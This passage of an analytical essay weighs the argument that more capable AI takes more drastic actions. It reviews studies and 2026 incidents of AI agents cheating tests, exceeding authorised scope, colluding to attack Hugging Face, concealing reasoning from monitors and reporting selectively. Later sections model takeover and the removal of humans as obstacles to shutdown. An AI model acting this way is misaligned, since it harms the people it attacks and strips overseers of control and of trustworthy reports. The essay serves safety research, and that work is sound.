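Any such limit also restricts what an AI can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead keep learning people's preferences while it works. The designer could correct it after seeing what it does, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what people want. The mosquito agent might then ask about the wetland before sending in the diggers. The designer wouldn't have to specify everything in advance, but the paper doesn't establish when this approach would prevent a catastrophe. A correction comes too late if the action is permanent, and an agent that is wrongly confident about its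 objective won't ask. People also need to understand a plan before they can say whether they want it.

### Systems that aren't strong maximisers

No physical system can maximise perfectly, because working out the best action in every situation would take too much computing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser. Grace describes a rough spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows further along, and, near the far end, a system that builds a vast mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

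A weak pseudo-agent makes some goal much more likely to be achieved while acting less like a maximiser than a person does. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of "if X, then do Y" rules. It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't find strange new ways to tidy because it doesn't search for them. She also imagines a more sophisticated AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. Such a system could become better at its job without becoming more drastic.

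Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed molecular assemblers, argued in 2019 that AI could reach a superhuman level as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a drug and another might check it for side effects, while people decide what to do with the results. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar case for AI tools. If a tool has an objective at all, that objective can end with a single task, so the tool has no incentive to keep running afterwards.

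The main reply is that competition favours agents. A company that uses separate services needs people to decide which service to use next, and a rival could save time and money by automating that work. Grace accepts that this incentive is real. Somebody could also connect many bounded services to a planner with a long-term goal, and the combined system would be an agent even if none of its parts was.

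But she argues that this incentive is limited, because customers will avoid strong maximisers if they tend to cause damage, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour systems with enough agency to be useful but not so much that the side effects outweigh the benefits. That will probably still be more agency than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the customer. Customers also react to damage they can see, so the market offers little protection against a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

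Events since 2022 support the reply about competition. In one of Grace's scenarios, customers mostly wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output. Companies now also sell agents that work on a task for hours. But an agent can finish a long programming task without being a strong maximiser, so this trend doesn't show that systems are moving to the far end of her spectrum.

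Another reply is that an inconsistent system will notice that it wastes effort and turn itself into a maximiser. Grace thinks there would be some pressure to do this, but that attempts could fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most such changes would make a system more consistent, but nobody knows how quickly this would happen.

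### Understanding what people want

A more capable system should also understand people better, and it might then reconsider a goal that harms them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. The usual argument assumes that AlphaGo+++ could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

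An ordinary chess program is no threat because it processes only what happens on the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to reason this broadly should also be able to question its goal. People do this when they let a child win at chess because the point of the game is to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon still accept that a system that only pursues the goals it is given could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

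Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could question its goal, but thinks it would rarely change it, because its only standard for judging another goal is the goal it already has. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and would normally keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches goals, and promises a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then switch, because switching leads to more paperclips.

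His reply depends on the difference between knowing a value and acting on it. A poker player can know how much an opponent wants to win and still take the opponent's money. Similarly, AlphaGo+++ could correctly work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness or break the Ten Commandments, but if its only goal is to win at Go, neither fact gives it a reason not to do it.

Knowledge alone would be enough only if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could discover them, and knowing them made it act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would undermine. Even if the Tall Order held, people might not be safe. If the true morality requires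 only maximising pleasure, a system that obeyed it might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström's reply is strong for a system with a single explicit goal, but weaker for one whose goals are vague or conflicting. He suggests that people change their goals fairly easily because they have no clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI whose goals emerge from training might also lack a clear view of them. Reflection could then change its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

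Better understanding can also help in a way that doesn't depend on moral truths. Developers can train a system to respect a wish only if the system can recognise it. A mosquito agent that knows how much the town values its wetland could still drain it, but its developers could train it to give that knowledge weight when choosing a plan.

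## Do more capable models take more drastic actions?

If the argument is right, a more capable system will sometimes take a drastic action that a weaker system with the same objective would not have found. To test this fairly, researchers would run several models many times each on the same task, with the same access, instructions and safeguards, and count how often each one oversteps.

A measured rate of zero drastic actions could mislead, because a weak model may have tried to overstep and failed. Researchers should therefore count attempts as well as successes. Models from different generations also differ in how their developers trained them. If a newer model oversteps more often, the main cause could be training that rewarded persistence rather than greater capability. The cleanest comparison would be between models of different capability trained with the same method.

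### Experiments with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came close to this design in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four simulated environments in which the reward used for training (the proxy reward) differed from what the designer wanted (the true reward), and trained agents of varying capability in each. They varied model size, training time, how finely the agent could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward than the weaker ones.

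In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. Similarly, when the mosquito agent switches from larvicide to draining the wetland, the value of its plan to the town drops by more than $3.4 million at once.

Since the task stayed the same while capability changed, this is good evidence that capability can make reward hacking worse. But finer control and clearer observations are more like better access than greater capability. The agents were also specialised programs that learned directly from a flawed reward, so the experiment can't show how often general-purpose models have flawed objectives.

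In a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, too much training against a reward model made a language model's answers worse. Marklund and colleagues cite the experiment as a study of optimisation pressure, which differs slightly from capability because a developer can increase it without making the model any better at other tasks.

### Cheating on programming tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared eight language models on ordinary programming tasks whose automatic tests had been changed to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, but the altered test required 3. The models were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed must have cheated.

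On tasks from real software projects, the more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of the tasks in which one test's expected answer was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and less capable model. On short, self-contained problems where one test's expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

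Small changes to the instructions sharply reduced cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, telling the models to stop and report any flawed test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, letting the models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

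This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, and its results are mixed. More capable models cheated more across the whole group but less among the Claude models, so training probably matters too. Wording also affected the cheating rates, so researchers can't safely compare rates from studies with different instructions. And altering a test file isn't drastic, because a programmer can restore the file in seconds.

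In June 2026, METR (2026) found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's time horizon reliably. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimated 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours. The interval for that estimate was very wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

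Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. Yet METR judged from other benchmark scores that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. This suggests that something other than capability contributed to the high rate. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect it.

Models from more than one company cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the test, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to get around restrictions on the test environment.

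### Two incidents in July 2026

In late July, some of AISI's test agents took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents based on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them.

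| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

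OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but according to AISI, they didn't specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage such behaviour but don't fully explain it, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

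The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why nearly all of them came from one model. The gap in the table is still weaker evidence than it looks. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts, they could account for part of the gap. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

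Earlier that month, a much larger group of agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents, which were supposed to be isolated, discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

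Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they organised large joint projects to get around this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

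As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. They were skilled enough to carry out the attack, but it seemed necessary to them because of a false belief. Equally skilled agents with better information might have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. The incident supports the claim that more capable systems can do more, but it doesn't show that better understanding leads to more drastic choices.

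It also isn't a comparison between models, because the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a "highly-persistent" internal model, and nobody gave weaker models the same opportunity under the same conditions. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

Neither incident comes close to rearranging matter on a large scale. The agents attacked code, accounts and data to pass a test. A plan to transform a landscape would need materials and equipment, and would include many more steps that can't be retried. The incidents are most relevant to step 4 of the argument, because the agents took actions nobody had intended rather than accept that they couldn't complete the task.

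### A simulated test of overreach

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation that gave agents no access to real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that GPT-5.5 faced fewer tests. It also reports that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but went beyond them.

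Of all the tests of overreach in 2026, this one comes closest to a fair comparison, and its results fit the argument's prediction. But the percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had completed 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%, the results would have been almost identical to AISI's, even though the two models were equally willing. AISI did find that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill at completing attacks isn't the whole explanation.

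Astra is certainly the more skilled of the two. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI asked models to take control of a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours, while Sol failed every time. AISI had authorized the attacks, so they were not overreach, but the results show how quickly the range of attacks open to a model can grow between generations. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

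Astra also showed some restraint in the overreach simulation. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything not listed out of scope, attacks became much rarer but didn't stop.

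AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack more freely because it expects no real victims, or less freely because it expects to be watched. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### The same models on other tests

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Its safety report on GPT-6 Astra says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also says that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond the permitted target in a test OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face incident.

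| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the permitted target in OpenAI's test | 48%, without safeguards | 0% |
| More serious warnings in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
| Changed its visible reasoning when instructed to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

These results are consistent because the situations differed. Ordinary coding work seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, but AISI designed its simulations to provide one. OpenAI also wrote its test with a known failure in mind, and may have trained Astra to avoid that failure. AISI's results suggest that such training might not carry over to a new situation. A model that oversteps half as often as its predecessor could also do more total damage if each case were more than twice as harmful.

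The last row of the table affects how much to trust the good results. Developers read a model's visible reasoning to check what it is doing, and that check is less reliable if the model can easily change what it displays. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that somebody was monitoring it. OpenAI says this doesn't mean Astra routinely deceives users.

METR had anticipated the problem in its report on Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had found it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but without some other way to detect misconduct, both good and bad behaviour would count as evidence of danger.

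OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in the company's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem and use training that rewards the right behaviour.

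OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on one of scientific work, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

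Behaviour therefore got worse from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 and returned to roughly its earlier level in GPT-6.2, although GPT-6.2 was more capable than GPT-6. If capability alone determined how often a model overstepped, GPT-6.2 should have overstepped more often than GPT-6. The blogger argues that similar scores mean behaviour is getting worse, because scores are more misleading when models recognise tests. That would weaken the comparison, but nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI has also published no rates for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how large the deterioration was.

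### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

A drastic plan with many steps requires a system to pursue the same goal from beginning to end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave inconsistently. They ran each model at least 30 times on most tasks and divided its errors into two parts:

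error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a robot should stop at a line. If it always stops 3 cm too far, as if it had the wrong target, its bias² is 9 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. If it stops 3 cm too far half the time and 3 cm short the other half, it has no consistent target. Its average position is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

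Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer and took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

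Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

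If this pattern continues, advanced AI will cause something like industrial accidents more often than it will steadily pursue a harmful goal. The pattern is good evidence against assuming that capable models automatically become consistent maximisers. The Qwen3 comparison also has an advantage over most of the 2026 evidence, because its models share a design and differ mainly in size. But it measures wrong answers to exam questions, which are very different from unauthorised attacks.

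Incoherence is also only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If a larger model cuts bias² from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 10, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but total error falls from 100 to 15. The larger model is far more reliable, so it would be better at carrying out a long plan, including a harmful one.

A model can also be inconsistent between runs and still pursue a goal within each one. Suppose all of AISI's simulated runs had presented Astra with the same situation, and each run scored 1 if Astra completed an attack and 0 if it didn't. The correct score is always 0 and Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, so the bias is 0.292, bias² is about 0.085 and the variance is about 0.207. Incoherence is then 71%, even though completing an attack takes a sustained series of deliberate steps. The same calculation would give 94%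 for Sol, which would make Astra, the more capable model, the more coherent one.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limit that matters even more for the argument. They chose tasks with clear targets, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They expect bias from a flawed training objective to become the main source of error as a model grows more capable and its other errors shrink. The mosquito agent is an extreme case, since it pursues the wrong target perfectly. So their results weaken the case for expecting goals to emerge by accident much more than they weaken the case for worrying about reward hacking.

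Agents can also correct one another's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, without changing the bias. They note that this is often impractical in the physical world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again. But the Hugging Face agents had a similar advantage because they shared results, divided up the work and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to run an experiment for the group. This helped them pursue one aim for several days.

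### What else changed

Newer models often work on longer tasks, which gives them more opportunities to overstep. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of overstepping at each step will do so at least once in 2% of 20-step tasks and in 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Comparing models by how often they overstep per step would correct for this, but it could hide a real danger, because developers give capable models long tasks when those models can complete them.

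Developers and testers may also give newer models more access than older ones had. A comparison across years then measures the effect of the access as well as the model. AISI had judged the risk of an open internet connection acceptable for earlier generations, and it admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Removing safeguards mainly limits how far the rates apply outside the test. The 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often the public version of Astra would attack someone, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Comparisons between models can still be fair if every model in the test lacks its classifiers, but they are less reliable when the safeguards differ. Finance.ua's figure of 48% is for Sol without safeguards, and if Astra had some during that test, they could explain part of its perfect score.

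Selective reporting may matter most for the list of incidents. Engadget mentions that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's Medicare system, a service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. Such a list doesn't include the number of runs without incidents, so it can't show how often they happen. Investigators also search harder after a serious incident. AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour after July. If it finds that older models also overstepped unnoticed, the apparent increase will shrink.

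Companies also choose which of their own tests to publish, and they have some control over what outsiders write. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on Sol before publication and could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, and Wijk and colleagues say they stand by theirs. Running many generations of models, including old ones, through the same simulations and publishing every attempt and result would provide stronger evidence. AISI's simulation did part of this with three OpenAI models, which is too few to separate the effect of capability from that of each model's training.

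## What would turn a drastic action into a human catastrophe?

If the mosquito agent drained the wetland, the town would be almost $3 million worse off, but its people would still be alive and able to switch the agent off. Step 6 of the argument requires human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki name three outcomes that would count as a human catastrophe. One is extinction. Another is a collapse after which the survivors can never rebuild what a viable civilisation needs. The third is permanent disempowerment, which requires no deaths, since people may be numerous and even prosperous but have lost all real influence over the future. Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't evidence for the others. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive in scattered places, so an argument that humans would go extinct also needs a cause that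 would kill those survivors, such as a change in the atmosphere or deliberate pursuit.

### From local damage to permanent loss

Damage can grow by repetition. If 10,000 towns use the same agent, a flaw in its objective could lead the copies to drain thousands of wetlands without coordinating. Damage can also spread through systems that depend on one another. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a communications failure hinders the emergency response, which delays repairs and prolongs the communications failure. They cite research on model networks in which this kind of dependence makes the combined system more fragile than its parts, but accept that the research doesn't establish a route to extinction.

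How much harm a drastic action does depends partly on how fast the damage grows compared with how fast people can respond. Suppose the authorities need ten days to stop harm that keeps doubling. In that time, it grows by about a quarter if it doubles every month, but about a thousandfold if it doubles every day.

To deal with irreversibility, Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, from the chance Q that people then avoid all three permanent outcomes:

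chance of permanent loss = C × (1 − Q) + G

G is the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. If C were 10%, Q 90% and G 2%, the total would be 3%, and two thirds of it would come from G. These figures are invented, and the paper contains none. Its formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever the real risk is.

The paper's conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes by itself are also more of a checklist than an argument. It adds persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards to capability, autonomy and access, but never specifies how these conditions combine. It also acknowledges that not all of them need to be present, since a single action could start a chain of failures that continues without the AI.

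The chapter on why intelligence alone is not enough bases its argument on the distinction between capability and power. Skill at cognitive tasks becomes influence through agency, resources, authority and coordination. A model that advises a dam's operators and a model that controls the gates may be equally clever, but only the second can flood the valley without anyone's approval. The chapter relies on distinctions like these rather than data. Its reasoning implies that a mediocre system in a critical role could do more harm than a brilliant one that only answers questions.

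### People harmed as a side effect

A system could kill people by using or spoiling what they need to live. Carlsmith counts "sufficient indifference" to food, water, air, energy and a habitable climate among the ways AI could disempower humanity. Grace explains why goals that seem compatible can still conflict over resources. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the agents have a reason to fight over it.

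A system's gain from taking the resources people need would depend on its reach. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect all the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth's share alone. A system confined to Earth would give up more by leaving farmland alone, because crops and pasture cover about a tenth of the planet's surface. A system that still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips would lose by harming them.

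So the share of its resources that a system would give up by sparing people shrinks as its reach grows. That share never falls to zero, however, and a maximiser that places no value on people wouldn't give up even a billionth. Even without any hostility, it might use Earth's materials first because they are nearest and going elsewhere would delay it. But a system that valued human survival even slightly more than the resources it would give up would leave people alone. A system with that much reach would therefore have to be almost completely indifferent to people to destroy them as a side effect, which is a stronger assumption than that its goals differ somewhat from theirs. A system might also value something that only resembles people, as the smile-maximiser does, and then human survival would not satisfy its goal.

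### People removed as an obstacle

A system might instead act against people because they could stop it. As Carlsmith points out, harming people could be useful to a system if they threatened its objective or competed with it for power, even if it didn't hate them or want to use the atoms in their bodies.

The gain here could be much larger than a billionth, because people who switch a system off deprive it of everything it could have achieved. Suppose a system gets everything it wants if it defeats all human opposition, and nothing if it tries and fails. If it leaves people alone, it gives up a share s of the resources and faces a probability q that they shut it down. A system that maximises its expected gain will attack only if

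chance of success > (1 − q) × (1 − s)

If s is one billionth, it needs a chance of success above 99% when q is 1%, and just over 60% when q is 40%.

A greater threat of shutdown makes an attack more attractive to an AI system, but people who can pose that threat are usually harder to defeat. If they can't threaten the system at all, it gains little by removing them. An attack to remove human obstacles is therefore most plausible when a system could win now but expects people to be able to stop it later. Even if people can't switch a system off, they might threaten it by building a rival, so a very powerful system could still have some motive to attack.

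Grace doubts that an attack would often be the best plan. She writes that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but that taking it over would be so difficult that the idea is laughable. She accepts that an AI would find it easier than she would, but asks whether it would be easy enough to make this the obvious plan. Her objection supports Thorstad's point that finding power useful is very different from seizing it. The objection is weaker against a system that expects people to shut it down soon, because such a system has less to lose.

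A system could also bargain. Carlsmith imagines that people might share power with a system, or confine it to some domain, if they were unable to eradicate its many hidden copies or unwilling to fight it because it controlled powerful weapons. He doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power. By the inequality above, a deal becomes fragile once the system's chance of winning a fight exceeds what the deal is worth to it.

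A single scenario can include both deliberate harm and harm as a side effect. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, summarises the main scenario of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It later pursues its goals with robots or nanotechnology, making Earth uninhabitable. The AI harms people deliberately to get their help, but the loss of a habitable planet is a side effect. Barak finds this story less realistic than ones with a chain of gradually improving systems, because it depends on a sudden jump in capability.

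### Institutions and early warnings

People can correct some failures easily. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory shuts down a model after noticing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. A model that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers would be much harder to deal with. Serious incidents can also lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough to avert a catastrophe.

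Nielsen adds that people often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one. The Montreal Protocol largely addressed the hole in the ozone layer, and the "population bomb" that many feared in the 1970s never happened. But he also thinks the world only narrowly avoided a large-scale nuclear war, and he worries that superintelligence would create many such threats at once, create them faster, and make them available to far more people.

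Small failures should provide warnings, because weak systems are easier to catch and worse at judging when they will be caught. Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on these warnings. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to tell only lies that they can't detect. As METR also feared, more capable systems may produce fewer warnings simply because they are better at avoiding detection. Some developers may also carry on despite warnings, much as emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

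The worst case is a first serious failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it. Suppose society has to go through five serious failures before it fixes the underlying problem. If each has a 5% chance of being permanent, society has a 77% chance of surviving all five, but if each has a 30% chance, that falls to 17%. Early warnings are therefore most useful when they come from systems too weak to do lasting damage, and rapid progress leaves less time to act on them. Carlsmith considers it possible that the period of obvious misbehaviour would be very short, because the understanding that makes power attractive to a system is similar to the understanding that helps it avoid getting caught.

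### Defenders, monitors and rival systems

Defenders will have AI too, so Grace argues that we should compare an AI agent with people who have equally advanced tools. For example, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist working in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the AI tools of late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage in rapidly changing conflicts, but less of one in large projects where the time it takes to use a tool matters little.

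She also thinks the total amount of machine thinking matters. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Between these extremes, the result would depend on how much of that thinking served the systems' own goals. She compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things that no individual can, but which people have mostly kept under control. The comparison is limited because corporations consist of people who can refuse to cooperate and who would die in the same catastrophe.

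Barak describes attack and defence as a game. In standard game theory, each player knows every available move, but a much more intelligent player could use moves that its opponent doesn't know exist. He reasons that if intelligence grows with computing power, defenders with more computing power than attackers should usually win, provided they use it wisely. He is fairly confident of this in cybersecurity, where AI can make bugs cheap to fix and give even a small business round-the-clock protection, but he is less confident about biological weapons. His argument works best against human attackers and helps much less if the defenders' own AI systems turn against them.

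Barak's answer to that problem depends on what he calls "bounded misalignment". When a current model fails at task X, the failure is usually related to X. The model may satisfy only the letter of the request, or break a common-sense rule to finish the task. It doesn't pretend to do X while pursuing an unrelated goal Z. If so, a model with a different task can monitor it, because they share no goal to collude on. If each monitor independently catches 70% of violations, three catch about 97% and five catch 99.8%. But adding monitors doesn't help if they all secretly share goal Z.

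Barak concedes that such scheming could emerge in more capable models, and wants developers to look for it throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding it. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture as evidence that capable models don't necessarily scheme. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. This is good evidence that models can follow long plans, but weak evidence about scheming, because the model had little to gain from scheming on that task. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, but their similar tasks gave them a common interest that an independent monitor wouldn't share.

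Other AI systems with different goals might also resist a takeover. But according to Carlsmith, copies of a system could coordinate better than human groups do, and even systems with different goals might cooperate against people. Competition between AI systems would protect people only if at least one powerful system had the goal of protecting them or needed their help. Chimpanzees are largely powerless against humans even though no single human rules the world.

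### When switching off costs too much

Even with good warnings and strong defences, people may be unwilling to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but can't provide an essential service without it. If a hospital relies on AI to schedule staff, order drugs and check prescriptions, switching it off could harm patients that day, while any harm from leaving it on would be less certain and come later. Each decision to wait could be reasonable even as staff gradually forget how to manage without the AI. This kind of dependence isn't inevitable, because independent backups and regular practice would make it easier to switch the system off.

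Switching off one system may also not stop what it started. Other copies may still be running, and people or programs may already have acted on its output. An off switch works best when operators know which parts are involved and can reach all of them in time.

Barak thinks that if AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. In his sketch, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. Unauthorised actions by some of these models reveal how powerful they have become. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it believes its advantage is temporary.

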